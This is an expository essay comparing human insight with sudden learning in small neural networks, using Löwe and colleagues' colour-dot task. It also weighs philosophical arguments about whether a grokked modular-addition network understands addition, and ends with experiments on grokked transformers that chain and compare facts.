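No one has found a counterpart to awareness in grokking, though one result can look like one. In Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's networks, the hidden layer was ready for new sums well before the networks used it to answer them. This differs from the children's unconscious shortcut, because the children were already answering faster before they reported the shortcut, while the networks' answers themselves lagged. Löwe and colleagues call the networks' kind of hidden learning "silent knowledge", meaning something already learned that doesn't yet affect behaviour.

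## People and networks compared on the same hidden-rule task

Löwe and colleagues found silent knowledge in networks they designed for a direct comparison with people. They gave 99 people and 99 very small networks the same task and changed it partway through without announcing the change. Comparing grokking with human puzzle-solving is harder because the tasks differ as well as the learners.

### Coloured dots

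On each trial, a person saw a cloud of 200 moving dots for two seconds and pressed one of two keys. The dots were all orange or all purple. Some drifted together along a diagonal while the rest moved in random directions. Each key was right for a different pair of the four diagonal directions. Participants knew only that they had to learn which clouds went with which key, and a happy or sad face after each answer showed whether they were right.

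The task got harder as fewer dots moved together, from 45 percent of them down to 5 percent. At the two noisiest levels, people got only 60 and 63 percent of trials right, where guessing would give 50 percent, and they didn't improve with practice.

For the first 400 trials, the colour was random. After that, orange always went with one key and purple with the other. People could still do well on the easy clouds by judging motion alone, but anyone who noticed the colour rule could get nearly every trial right. A large improvement on the noisiest clouds therefore had to come from colour. The researchers could track, trial by trial, whether a person was using the rule, which isn't possible with most insight puzzles because people solve them only once.

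After another 400 trials, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed a rule and used the colour. The analysis included 99 people, after the researchers excluded 96 others who had judged less than 85 percent of the easier clouds correctly before the colour rule began. Earlier studies with similar tasks and no such cut-off found the same kind of switch.

### Deciding which switches were sudden

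Networks can't fill in a questionnaire, so Löwe and colleagues needed a criterion that used only the answers. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's accuracy on the noisiest trials and calculated its slope at the midpoint:

steepness = m × (y_max − y_min) / 4

Here y_min and y_max are the accuracies before and after the rise, and m sets how sharply the curve climbs between them. They also corrected for how well the curve fitted the data.

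Accuracy over a handful of trials varies, so a curve can be steep by chance. The team therefore tested another 20 people on a version in which colour never became useful. These people had no rule to discover, so the steepest curve among them shows how large a jump can occur by chance. The team counted anyone in the main group with a steeper curve as having made an insight-like switch, and 49 of the 99 people met this criterion.

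Of those 49, 39 also said that they had used the colour, which is the 79.6 percent agreement that the paper reports. Löwe (2024), in *Insight under the learning lens*, a doctoral thesis that includes this study, gives the full counts:

| | Said they used colour | Said they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden switch | 39 | 10 |
| No sudden switch | 18 | 32 |

The curve and the questionnaire agree for 71 of the 99 people (72 percent), compared with about half expected by chance. The 18 people who used colour without a sudden switch may have learned the rule gradually. Another 10 switched suddenly but said they hadn't used colour. Luck would explain about two of them, because with 20 controls about one person in 21 should beat the steepest control by chance, and 42 people reported no colour use. Some of the others may have used colour without knowing it, like the children in Siegler and Stern's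 study who used a shortcut before they could report it.

Earlier studies had used a simpler criterion, 75 percent correct on the hardest trials. It matched people's reports better, with a correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.44 for the counts in the table. Löwe and colleagues rejected it because it doesn't distinguish a sudden switch from gradual improvement. Response times, which the new criterion doesn't use, support it. On the noisy trials, the sudden switchers answered in 748 milliseconds on average, compared with 924 for everyone else.

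### The results side by side

Each network received two numbers per trial, one for motion and one for colour, instead of dots. The researchers paired every network with a person and adjusted the strength of its motion signal until their accuracy before the colour rule began was about equal at each noise level. They gave the networks 600 initial training trials instead of 200 and chose a learning rate that matched people's average speed. They used 99 control networks for the steepness criterion.

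| | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden switch | 49 of 99 | 46 of 99 |
| Average delay after the rule began | 130 trials | 175 trials |
| Range of delays | 0 to 300 trials | 100 to 400 trials |
| Accuracy on the noisiest trials just before the switch | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on the noisiest trials just after the switch | 83% | 86% |

The networks showed all the behavioural signs the team was looking for: they improved abruptly, the delay before they improved varied widely, and only some of them switched. They took slightly longer to switch than people did. Each network had the same starting accuracy and trial order as a human partner, but networks whose partners switched were no more likely to switch than chance would predict. Whether a network switched therefore didn't depend much on either factor.

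The near match between 49 and 46 is less impressive than it looks, because the share of networks that switch depends on the training settings. The paper says the strength of one training pressure was "arbitrarily set", and a stronger setting makes fewer networks switch. More noise in training raises the share from none to all. The networks also faced a stricter test than people did, because the steepest of 99 controls tends to be steeper than the steepest of 20. The more informative result is that one very simple system can produce all these signs together.

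### How the network hides what it is learning

In this network, each input passes through two multipliers, a weight (w) and a gate (g):

output = sign(g_m w_m x_m + g_c w_c x_c + η)

The subscripts m and c stand for motion and colour, x is the input, and η is a little random noise. The sign of the total, plus or minus, decides which key the network chooses. After every trial, gradient descent changes all four multipliers to reduce this loss:

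loss = ½(g_m w_m x_m + g_c w_c x_c + η − y)² + λ(|g_m| + |g_c|)

The right answer, y, is either 1 or −1. The second part is a penalty on the size of the gates, with a strength λ of 0.07, and the weights carry no such penalty. For the colour input, the updates are

change in w_c = α × g_c × x_c × e + noise

change in g_c = α × w_c × x_c × e − αλ × sign(g_c) + noise

where α is the learning rate, 0.6, and e is the right answer minus the total that the network computed. The term with λ always pushes the gate towards zero.

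While colour is random, x_c × e averages out to roughly zero, so only the noise and the penalty have a lasting effect. The penalty keeps the colour gate almost shut, but nothing pulls the colour weight back towards zero, so its random nudges add up. If the nudges are typically about 0.05 in size, a weight moved only by this noise would end up about 1.1 away from zero on average after the 800 trials before the rule begins. The actual average was about 0.8, with 1.2 in the networks that later switched suddenly and 0.4 in the others. The colour gates were equally close to zero in both groups, so this difference did not show in the networks' behaviour.

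These weights are the silent knowledge, though at this stage they are better described as a lucky head start, because colour doesn't predict anything yet and the weights have only drifted. A weight of −1.2 would work as well as 1.2, because the gate can also turn negative, making the product positive. The network starts learning about colour when the rule begins, and this learning is silent for a while. Within five trials, the colour gates of the networks that later switched had much larger gradients than those of the other networks, although their answers hadn't yet changed.

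### Why the switch is fast

Once the rule applies, x_c is about 0.22 in the direction of the right answer, so every trial on which the network's total falls short pushes the colour gate open. The gate can grow steadily only if this push is stronger than the penalty. Suppose the total falls short by 0.3 on average, a value chosen only for illustration. Leaving out the noise, the equations give these changes per trial:

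| Colour weight | Push from errors | Penalty | Net change in gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.016 | 0.042 | −0.026 (stays shut) |
| 1.2 | 0.048 | 0.042 | +0.006 |
| 1.6 | 0.063 | 0.042 | +0.021 |
| 2.0 | 0.079 | 0.042 | +0.037 |

With a weight of 0.4, the colour gate falls back to zero whenever noise opens it a little. With a weight of 1.2, it opens, but very slowly at first. An open gate lets the weight grow, because the update for w_c contains g_c, and a larger weight opens the gate faster. A weight of 2.0 is two thirds larger than 1.2 but opens the gate more than six times as fast. The growth slows only when colour has removed most of the error. By the end, the switchers' colour gates averaged 0.7 and their motion gates had shrunk from 0.5 to 0.2.

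The change looks even sharper because the network's answer depends only on the sign of the total, so a small colour signal is enough once it outweighs the noise. If the motion input contributed nothing, a network with a colour weight of 1.2 would be right about 54 percent of the time with its colour gate at 0.02, and about 85 percent of the time with the gate at 0.2. The switchers' colour gates averaged 0.2 at the moment of the switch.

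To test the head start, the researchers gave 99 new networks the larger weights they had measured in the switchers. The share that made a sudden switch rose from 46.5 to 70.7 percent, so the head start helps a network switch but doesn't guarantee it. No network switched suddenly without noise in its updates, but a small amount in the colour weight and gate alone was enough to produce many switches. Adding noise only to the motion weight and gate had very little effect.

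### Other penalties and a larger network

Penalties like the one on the gates are a form of regularization, which keeps a network's weights small. Löwe and colleagues used a version called L1, which pushes a gate towards zero equally hard whatever its size. They also tried the more familiar L2 version, which is similar to weight decay. Its push weakens as the gate shrinks, so the gate never quite closes. They tested networks with no penalty as well, and repeated all three versions in a network with a hidden layer of 48 units.

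| Penalty on the gates | Two-input networks that switched | Average delay | Hidden-layer networks that switched suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 46% | 175 trials | 18% |
| L2 | 96% | about 100 trials | 52% |
| None | 99% | about 70 trials | 79% |

In the two-input networks, only the L1 penalty produced the human pattern. With L2, nearly every network switched abruptly, and the switches clustered soon after the rule began. Without a penalty, almost all the networks began using colour even sooner, but less abruptly. In the last block before the researchers explained the rule, the L2 networks got 97 percent of the noisiest trials right and the networks without a penalty got 100 percent, compared with 82 percent for people. The L1 networks resembled people partly because the penalty hindered them.

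The results are less clear for networks with a hidden layer. Löwe and colleagues say that the pattern carries over, since 18.2 percent of the L1 networks switched abruptly and their delays varied widely. But about half of the people switched, which is closer to the 52 percent of L2 networks that did. The case for L1 in these networks therefore depends on how widely the delays varied, not on how many networks switched.

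### What the match shows about people

Several psychologists and neuroscientists have proposed that insight depends on a process separate from ordinary gradual learning. Other computer models of insight add components for such a process, for example separate stores for conscious and unconscious knowledge, or a part that monitors which strategy is working. Löwe and colleagues' network follows the same update rule before, during and after the switch. Gradual learning can therefore produce abrupt, delayed and selective improvement, so these signs alone do not establish that people have a special process for insight.

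People may still have such a process, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. The paper describes the network as a conceptual model and doesn't try to imitate the brain. It says that present-day machines can't have aha moments because they lack awareness of their own thinking, but suggests that in people the aha feeling could result from the sudden change in behaviour rather than being a sign of a separate kind of learning.

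In a control experiment, the researchers removed the feedback after each trial in the main task and told participants only their average accuracy at the end of each block. They also made the hardest clouds completely random. Löwe reports that about a fifth of the participants still switched suddenly, though the thesis gives the sample size as 61 in one place and counts 6 switchers out of 29 in another. Fewer people switched than in the main experiment, but those who did must have found the rule without being told whether each answer was right. They could have noticed, for instance, that colour went with motion on the easy clouds. The network can't learn this way, because every update needs the right answer.

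There is some evidence that people also have silent knowledge. Löwe describes a 2015 brain-imaging study by Schuck and colleagues in which people judged which corner of a frame a coloured patch was closest to, and colour later began to predict the answer. The researchers could detect the colour strategy in activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, immediately before people started using it. This fits the idea that a strategy develops before it shows in behaviour, although the network's head start began much earlier, before the rule existed.

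In a follow-up, Löwe's team looked for signs of regularization in sleep. People did the dot task in two sessions with a nap in between while the researchers recorded their brain activity. Those who reached N2 sleep, a stage deeper than dozing, were more likely to switch afterwards. How steeply the recorded activity fell off at higher frequencies predicted switching better than the sleep stage alone. Löwe takes this as a hint that sleep regularizes the brain, but the published paper calls the link between this steepness and regularization indirect.

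### How close this is to grokking

Löwe and colleagues cite the OpenAI team's grokking paper as earlier support for the idea that gradual training can produce insight-like behaviour. The two cases share a mechanism in which a better solution gains strength while something else determines the answers, and performance changes quickly once the better solution is strong enough. Restricted loss in Nanda's network, like the colour weights and gates here, measures progress that isn't yet visible in the answers. The most similar grokking model is Gning and Dohmatob's, in which the weight on a faint but useful input is also the product of two trained numbers and so grows slowly at first.

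But the delays have different causes. In grokking, the rule the network eventually learns is present from the first step. In the dot task, the rule was absent from people's first 400 trials and the networks' first 800, so the delay measures how long a learner takes to detect that the rule has appeared.

The dot networks also had nothing to memorize, because each trial used freshly generated numbers. The motion strategy worked as well on new trials as on old ones, though it was unreliable when the motion was faint. Unlike a grokking network on its plateau, a dot network that hasn't found the colour rule keeps making errors during training, and those errors eventually open the colour gate.

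In the dot task, a stronger regularization penalty makes switches rarer and later because it suppresses the better solution, but in many grokking runs stronger weight decay shortens the delay before the network generalizes.

The dot networks needed a few hundred trials to find the rule, about as many as the participants did, whereas Nanda's network took thousands of passes through its training sums.

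However, the case for restructuring is weaker in the dot networks. The paper is inconsistent on this point, since it describes the model as lacking complex mechanisms "such as restructuring" but also says the model shows how fast restructuring can occur. The network receives motion and colour as two separate, ready-made inputs, and the switch only changes how much each counts. In Liu and Kitouni's small addition network, by contrast, training rearranged the positions of the numbers themselves.

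## Whether finding a general algorithm counts as understanding

A network that has grokked modular addition has a method that works on sums that were not in its training data. Whether having such a method counts as understanding is a separate question from whether the network found it by anything like insight. The philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a paper for the journal Philosophical Studies, that the network understands in one particular sense.

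Most of the paper is about large language models. Beckmann and Queloz start from an idea common among philosophers, that understanding something means seeing connections, and they look for three kinds of connection inside these models. Conceptual understanding connects the many forms in which one thing can appear. For example, one internal pattern in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. State-of-the-world understanding connects such patterns into facts, such as the bridge being in San Francisco. Principled understanding connects facts through a compact procedure that can produce them. The main example is the addition network that Nanda's team analyzed.

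Step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. The trained network carries out a procedure that gives the right answer for every input of the task.
2. This procedure replaces a store of separate facts.
3. Replacing separate facts with one procedure that connects them, and thereby becoming able to handle new cases, is what principled understanding consists in.
4. So the network has principled understanding of modular addition.

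Experiments can check the first two premises. The third is a claim about what understanding is, and it draws on several conflicting philosophical accounts.

### The philosophy behind the third premise

Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science adds to understanding by reducing the number of separate facts that people have to accept without explanation. For instance, the theory that gases consist of moving molecules explains several laws about gases that people would otherwise have to accept separately. Philip Kitcher developed the idea in 1981, arguing that a theory unifies a subject when a few patterns of argument, used repeatedly, are enough to derive many different conclusions. Someone who can derive every entry in an addition table in the same way has to accept far fewer separate facts than someone who has memorized the table.

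Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* defines understanding in terms of this saving. He tells of a fellow graduate student who memorized an entire logic proof to write it out quickly in an exam, and who would have been lost if he had forgotten one small step. An experienced logician remembers the main idea and the rules of the system, and rebuilds the rest. Wilkenfeld thinks this ability to rebuild a lot from a little is understanding itself, not just a result of it.

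By his definition, one person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate description. The description's length includes both a general hypothesis about the data and whatever else is needed to recover the particular data. For a long sequence that alternates between 0 and 1, the hypothesis is one short rule, and the only addition is that the sequence starts with 0.

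Other philosophers explain understanding primarily in terms of abilities. In an example from Alison Hills, someone accepts on another person's word that it is right to give to charity because people owe help to the very needy, but only dimly grasps how the two claims are related. Stephen Grimm, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), says this person lacks "cognitive control", the ability to manipulate the two claims and draw various inferences from their relationship.

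Grimm's own view is similar. He compares what a person grasps to a map of what depends on what. The map is "mobile" because its parts can take different values. Someone who grasps it properly can anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. A car mechanic who understands engines can do this even with an engine she hasn't seen before.

Jonathan Kvanvig holds that to understand a subject is to grasp the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information about it. He describes this grasping, or seeing, as the subjective element of understanding and the connections as the objective element.

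Beckmann and Queloz draw on all of these accounts and write that the addition circuit "functionally satisfies the main conditions for explanatory understanding". It relies on facts of geometry, brings many sums under one principle and compresses a store of examples. It also gets new sums right, which they take to show the inferential abilities that go with grasping. But a network could meet only some of these conditions.

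### A rule in place of a table

The first premise holds for this network if "every input" means the 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums in the table. It is harder to say whether a rule for so few cases is worth much.

Beckmann and Queloz contrast understanding with a case from Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in an enormous stored table. Block argued that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, not just on whether the behaviour is right.

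A table for conversation would be impossibly large, but one for modular addition is tiny. At just under 7 bits per answer, all 12,769 answers fit into about 11 kilobytes, so Block's machine is a real alternative here. During its plateau the network was close to such a table, with about 3,800 entries filled in and the rest missing. The rule matters for the roughly 8,900 other sums, where stored training answers don't help unless the sum is a training sum with its two numbers swapped. The small domain limits how much there is to understand, but it doesn't make the rule equivalent to a table.

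Millière and Buckner use the same experiment to argue against the view that language models are giant lookup tables, since it shows that a transformer can learn a general, rule-like algorithm. Their conclusion is weaker than Beckmann and Queloz's and doesn't depend on a theory of understanding.

For the second premise, Beckmann and Queloz cite *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that a network's internal complexity typically falls as it moves from memorizing to generalizing. One measure of this complexity is minimum description length, which Wilkenfeld also uses in an account of understanding.

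The measure has to be indirect because the network itself doesn't get smaller. The OpenAI team's network had about 400,000 weights, which take up 1.6 megabytes in the usual 32-bit format whether or not the network has grokked. The whole addition table modulo 97 would fit into 8 kilobytes, about a two-hundredth of that. After grokking, less of the detail in the weights matters for the answers.

The grokked network also still relies on some memorization. As Millière and Buckner point out, the table at the start of the network essentially memorizes which rotation goes with each number. The network stores 113 codes, each with two coordinates for each of its five circles, and derives the sums from these codes.

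Networks can also learn a rule without losing the facts they stored. The OpenAI team's networks could learn the general method and still remember hundreds of planted wrong answers. That needn't count against understanding. Wilkenfeld knows the multiplication table up to 12 by heart, but thinks he understands multiplication because he can also work out the products by repeated addition. On his account, understanding depends on having the short description, so the second premise is stronger than it needs to be.

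Replacing memorization with a general algorithm does matter when the two compete. In Nanda's network, most of the circuit formed while memorized answers still outweighed it on new sums. Beckmann and Queloz describe something similar in language models, which contain a circuit that handles the logical form of an argument correctly but is overridden when the premises are absurd, such as "All apples are vegetations." If having the right circuit were enough for understanding, the network would have understood modular addition well before it could do a new sum. An account based on abilities dates the understanding to the jump in accuracy on new sums, which seems closer to how people use the word "understanding."

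### The pocket calculator

A pocket calculator also adds by a general procedure. Its simple circuit correctly adds all 100 million pairs of numbers of up to four digits, but hardly anyone thinks it understands arithmetic. If a compact general procedure is enough for principled understanding, the calculator has it too.

Beckmann and Queloz accept that some general procedures fall short. Their example is the induction head, a circuit that helps language models continue repeated text. If a text has already mentioned Michael Jordan and the word "Michael" comes up again, the induction head makes "Jordan" more likely as the next word. It works for any pair of words, even random ones. They say it doesn't embody a principle, because it doesn't connect facts. But the calculator's procedure does connect facts, of the same sort as the network's procedure.

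One reply is that engineers gave the calculator its procedure, while the network discovered its own. This difference is real, since nobody told the network about circles, but it is hard to turn into a difference in understanding. Suppose someone copies the trained weights into an untrained network. The copy has the same circuit and gives the same answer to every sum. If understanding requires discovery, the copy does not understand modular addition, even if the original does.

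Philosophers disagree about whether it matters how a person came to grasp something, but their disagreement is mostly about luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kvanvig's case of a history book full of false statements, which a reader's dyslexia miraculously turns into true ones. Kvanvig thinks the reader could still come to understand the period. Duncan Pritchard and others think understanding requires a reliable source or method. On either view, the calculator does no worse than the network, because the engineers who design calculators are at least as reliable as gradient descent. People also don't need to discover something themselves to understand it, since a student who learned a proof from a teacher, and can now use and adapt it, understands it.

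A defender could appeal instead to Morita (2024), who holds that to understand why something is so is to acquire cognitive abilities. The network acquired an ability in training, whereas the calculator was built with one. But on this account, a copy of the trained network would not understand, even though it can do everything the original can, because it acquired nothing through learning.

The discovery is better evidence about training than about the finished circuit. Training found the rule using the examples, the optimizer and a weight decay setting that the researchers chose. Beckmann and Queloz count a "pursuit of simplicity via weight decay" as one sign that the circuit meets the conditions for justified understanding, but they also conclude that language models don't strive for simplicity as people do. In the addition network, too, any pursuit of simplicity happened during training,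 and the finished circuit only applies the rule.

The other reply is that understanding comes in degrees, so a calculator may have a very small amount. Wilkenfeld allows for low-grade cases. In his example, his six-year-old daughter understands why he is late from work when he says a meeting ran long, and his spouse, who has been stuck in meetings, understands it better. But if the network understands addition only as much as a calculator or a few logic gates do, that is a poor reason to describe grokking as a change from memorization to understanding.

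### Running a rule and grasping it

A clerk with a table of cosines and a sheet of instructions could work through the network's algorithm by hand and get every answer right without realizing that the answers were sums. The philosopher John Searle used a similar case, a man who knows no Chinese but answers messages in Chinese by following instructions. Wilkenfeld compares the student who memorized the proof to this man.

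Beckmann and Queloz argue from the procedure to grasping in two steps. They associate grasping with inferential abilities, citing Hills and Grimm, and then treat the network's success on unseen sums as a display of those abilities. The second step is weaker. By Wilkenfeld's summary, the abilities Hills has in mind include following, constructing and modifying an explanation. The network makes only one kind of inference, from two numbers to their sum. Its input format cannot represent an explanation or the question of which number added to 100 gives 37.

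Grimm's test is easier to pass. It requires a mind to anticipate what happens to one thing when another changes, and the network gives the right new sum whenever either number changes. A calculator does too, which suggests that the test should require grasping more relationships than those between two inputs and one output.

Some philosophers doubt that understanding takes any special abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Emily Sullivan, who argues that ordinary knowledge already requires abilities. To know that a traffic light is red, for example, a person must also be able to get the colour right if it were different. Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities involved in understanding "especially unspecial". If they are right, the network could understand without unusual mental powers. But its ability to give different answers to different inputs would be only weak evidence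 of understanding, because knowledge requires that ability too.

Linda Zagzebski sets a higher standard. She holds that understanding is transparent to the person who has it and brings an ability to give reasons. It would be odd to say that someone understood the American Civil War but couldn't explain how its parts were related. The addition network fails this standard, since it only outputs scores for 113 symbols. Grimm, however, thinks that people can have understanding they can't put into words, so on his view the network's inability to explain doesn't settle whether it understands. Its lack of an aha feeling matters even less. Henk de Regt argues that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and his distinction between the two is now widely influential.

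Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that matching a model's circuits to everyday psychological categories such as beliefs and intentions is too fragile. (This is Daniel Friedman, not Michael Friedman, who wrote about unification.) Modular addition is a favourable case for Beckmann and Queloz, because researchers can check the network's behaviour on every possible input. The fragile step is going from "this circuit adds" to "this circuit grasps addition". Further study of the weights could make the first claim more certain without supporting the second.

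### Getting the sum and knowing why

A person who understands why 100 + 50 gives 37 modulo 113 can explain that 150 is 37 more than 113. The network uses trigonometric identities instead and never forms the number 150.

Beckmann and Queloz treat these identities as part of an explanatory network and stress that they are true, but the identities are about angles. They give sums modulo 113 only because rotating in steps of 1/113 of a circle follows the same pattern as adding modulo 113. The neural network's success depends on this match, but nothing in its calculation represents the match or uses it as a reason. Similarly, a slide rule multiplies numbers by adding lengths, which works because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying, but we don't credit the slide rule with understanding logarithms.

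Rotation may be a good explanation of modular addition, perhaps even a better one than the subtraction rule, because it shows at a glance why the count starts again. A teacher might well draw a clock to explain this to a student, but the network uses rotation to get the answer rather than to explain anything.

How much this matters depends on what counts as an explanation. For Kitcher, explaining a sum means deriving it by a pattern that can also be used to derive many others. The network's calculation has that form, so on his account there is little more to ask about why the answer is right. On Hills's account, understanding why requires being able to work with the explanation itself, which the network can't do.

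In an example from Pritchard, someone learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. He thinks she now knows why the tides rise and fall, but would keep asking questions until she saw how cause and effect were connected. Unlike her, the network has no claim about the cause, but it can work out thousands of cases, while she can't yet predict a single tide.

### What the symbols stand for

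The network's symbols were never connected to anything outside the table, and the table doesn't determine which number each symbol is. Suppose someone doubles every number in every sum, modulo 113. Then 100 becomes 87, 50 becomes 100 and 37 becomes 74. The sum 100 + 50 = 37 turns into 87 + 100 = 74, which is also true modulo 113. The same thing happens with any multiplier m from 2 to 112:

if a + b = c, then ma + mb = mc (modulo 113)

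There are 111 ways to exchange the numbers' names that leave the addition table unchanged. Only zero keeps its name, because adding it changes nothing. You can't tell even from the complete table which symbol means 1, or that 61 comes right after 60. No frequency is more natural than another for the network either, because renaming the numbers turns a circle with one frequency into a circle with a different one.

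Renaming the symbols can turn a multiplication table into an addition table, as it did in Nguyen's work. If a network learns such a table from bare symbols, nothing inside it determines whether it is adding or multiplying.

Millière and Buckner give three conditions for representation that help identify what is missing. On mainstream philosophical accounts, a pattern of activity represents something only if it carries information about that thing, influences behaviour in a way that matters for the task, and can misrepresent it. The angle codes carry information about positions on the cycle, and the deletion experiments show that the network's answers depend on them.

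The third condition requires a standard for error. Beckmann and Queloz cite the argument that training provides one, because it selects internal states for their effects and so gives them a function they can fail to perform. A code can therefore err by putting a symbol in the wrong position on the cycle. But nothing in training depended on which symbol was 1, so no code has the function of marking that symbol. By these standards the network represents positions on a cycle but not the number 1.

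Beckmann and Queloz could accept this and make a weaker claim. They take understanding to mean apprehending relational structure, and renaming the elements preserves that structure. On this view, the network understands a cycle of 113 places, which is a respectable thing to understand, since mathematicians study such cycles without caring what the elements are.

The addition network has the highest kind of understanding in Beckmann and Queloz's hierarchy, but little of the kinds that are supposed to lie beneath it. A child who learns to add hours on a clock can also count five biscuits and five fingers, and knows that these have something in common with five hours. Beckmann and Queloz call this kind of link between different appearances of one thing conceptual understanding. The network receives each number only as a single symbol, so it has very little of this understanding. The closest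 it comes is in its sums, because 113 different pairs add up to 37 and a clock network places all of them at the same angle.

### Understanding that isn't human

Beckmann and Queloz don't expect machine understanding to resemble human understanding. When the language model Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the sum at roughly 92 while others work out its final digits, and together they give 95. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms, and they see a hint of the same thing in the five circles in the addition network. They conclude that people need ideas of understanding that don't depend on the particulars of human minds. They also warn that a model whose real understanding is hidden among shallow shortcuts doesn't deserve the trust that people give to a mind with a few unifying principles.

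Wilkenfeld, whom they cite on compression, takes the opposite view. His definition covers only persons, and he regards this as an advantage if understanding is characteristically human. The restriction also rules out some compression that doesn't amount to understanding. A computer could shorten a proof by noting where strings of similar symbols occur without understanding the proof, but Wilkenfeld counts only compression that would help a person reconstruct the information.

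If Beckmann and Queloz drop the restriction so that the network counts as understanding, they need another way to tell understanding from efficient storage, because otherwise a compressed file of the addition table would also count.

Generalization is the obvious candidate. A compressed file of training sums gives back only those sums, while the grokked circuit also gives the missing ones. Wilkenfeld's own reasons point this way, since he says the larger benefit of compression is avoiding overfitting, which means fitting the accidents of the available data so closely that predictions suffer. A network benefits from that as much as a person does, so his reason for valuing understanding extends to networks even though his definition doesn't.

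### Which objections survive on which account

The answer depends on which account of understanding the third premise uses.

| Account | Does the grokked network understand? | Objections that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Unification (Friedman, Kitcher) | Yes, but only the cycle | The calculator qualifies too, and the symbols aren't tied to numbers |
| Compression that generalizes, in any system | Yes, and better than when it was memorizing | The same two |
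| Compression in persons (Wilkenfeld) | No | The network isn't a person |
| Anticipating changes (Grimm) | Perhaps, within one small table | The calculator passes the same test |
| Handling explanations (Hills) | No | It runs the rule without being able to explain or modify it |
| Grasping as a subjective element (Kvanvig) | No evidence that it does | Running a rule doesn't show grasping |

The task's small size is not a serious objection on any of these accounts, because people can understand small things. The relabelling objection applies to all of them, but it only bears on what the network understands.

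The calculator is the strongest objection to saying that the grokked network understands. An account of understanding loose enough to include the network also includes the calculator, while Hills's account excludes both. Only a condition about how the procedure came about would distinguish them, and that condition would also distinguish a trained network from its exact copy.

Beckmann and Queloz can accept this, because their main opponents think that language models contain nothing beyond word statistics. To answer them, Beckmann and Queloz need only show that training can produce a compact procedure that connects many facts. If they define "principled understanding" as having such a procedure, the first two premises establish their conclusion, provided the second is loosened to allow for leftover memories. This doesn't settle whether the network understands modular addition as a person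 does. On the accounts that come closest to describing a person's understanding, the evidence from the circuit doesn't show that it does.

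## What a grokked network can do with what it has learned

Someone who understands how to add hours on a clock can also subtract them and use the same idea for days of the week. Philosophers who tie understanding to abilities expect this kind of carry-over. It is hard to test in a network that adds modulo 113, because the network's only possible inputs are 12,769 sums. Several research groups have therefore built tasks that let them combine facts in new ways or add facts later, and others have reused parts of a grokked network in a different task.

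### Chaining two facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer to chain facts. If Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, the network should be able to complete "Barack's wife was born in". It has to do this in one pass, without writing down "Michelle" first.

The team made up 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 random relations to others, for 40,000 facts in all. They trained the network on every fact, along with about 274,000 two-step questions and their answers. They built those questions from only 95 percent of the facts, so the other 2,000 appeared in training only on their own. These isolated facts test whether the network had learned to chain facts in general, or only the ones used in its training questions.

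The network answered over 99 percent of its training examples correctly after about 14,000 steps. Up to then, its best score on new two-step questions about the practised facts was 9.2 percent. That score approached 100 percent after roughly 50 times as many steps, so the network grokked the task. Its score on two-step questions about the isolated facts stayed at zero, even after 2 million steps.

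To find out why, Wang and colleagues replaced the network's internal values at one point with those from a slightly different question and checked whether the answer changed. They found that the first five layers look up the first fact (Barack's wife is Michelle) and pass "Michelle" on to the last three, which look up the second (Michelle was born in 1964). Each layer has its own weights, so the network needs one copy of a fact in the lower layers to use it in the first step and another in the upper layers to use it in the second. Training leads the network to store the upper copy only if the fact comes second in some training question, which never happens with an isolated fact. When a question combines isolated facts, the network can complete the first step but has no stored copy of the second fact where it needs one.

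The efficiency account of grokking fits this case well. Memorizing the facts and every two-step answer means storing about 314,000 items, while chaining needs at most two copies of 40,000 facts. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of two-step questions per fact, the network generalized sooner. At 18 per fact, it reached 96.7 percent on new questions before it had finished fitting its training set. Adding more entities while keeping that ratio fixed made no difference, which they take as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size. The two findings may not conflict, though, because the rotation method for addition needs about the same capacity however many sums the network trains on, while a chaining circuit has to store more as the number of facts grows.

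### Comparing two facts

The same kind of network did much better at comparisons. Wang and colleagues invented 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each, such as age, and the network had to learn that if Ann is 30 and Bill is 40, Ann is younger. They again kept some of the facts, here 10 percent, out of the two-fact training questions. As before, the network generalized only through grokking, but this time it could also answer two-fact questions about the facts they had kept out.

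The network's circuit explains the difference. The lower layers look up both ages in parallel, and the upper layers compare them. The network stores every fact in the same place and needs only one copy of each, so it can use an isolated fact as easily as any other.

Chaining and comparing both take two facts and a simple rule, and a person who could do one with any facts they knew could surely do the other. In the network, whether the rule carried over to other facts depended on which layers looked them up. If we measure understanding by abilities, the chaining network understands chaining for some of its facts and not for others, although it has learned all of them equally well.

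In a harder version of the comparison task, the team left some people's ages out of training and gave only comparisons between them and other people. Suppose Ann is younger than Bill, Bill is 30, Carl is 40 and Carl is younger than Dana. Then Ann is younger than Dana, but to infer this the network has to pick Bill and Carl from many possible intermediaries. The grokked network answered 99.3 percent of such questions correctly, where guessing gives 33.3 percent. It had also inferred most of the missing ages, though its training did not require this.

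Wang and colleagues compared the small network's 99.3 percent with the results of two language models of the time, GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received the facts as text and scored 37.3 percent at best. The network's result is impressive without this comparison, which is uneven because the network had trained on the facts at length, while the language models were given them for the first time. Both language models are also now far out of date.

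### Whether the wait is worth it

If every layer used the same weights, one copy of a fact would be enough for both steps. Wang and colleagues found that a similar design improved chaining with isolated facts. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), He, Zhang and colleagues used weight-sharing networks on the same kind of invented facts to test whether a grokked network is any better than one that never went through the delay.

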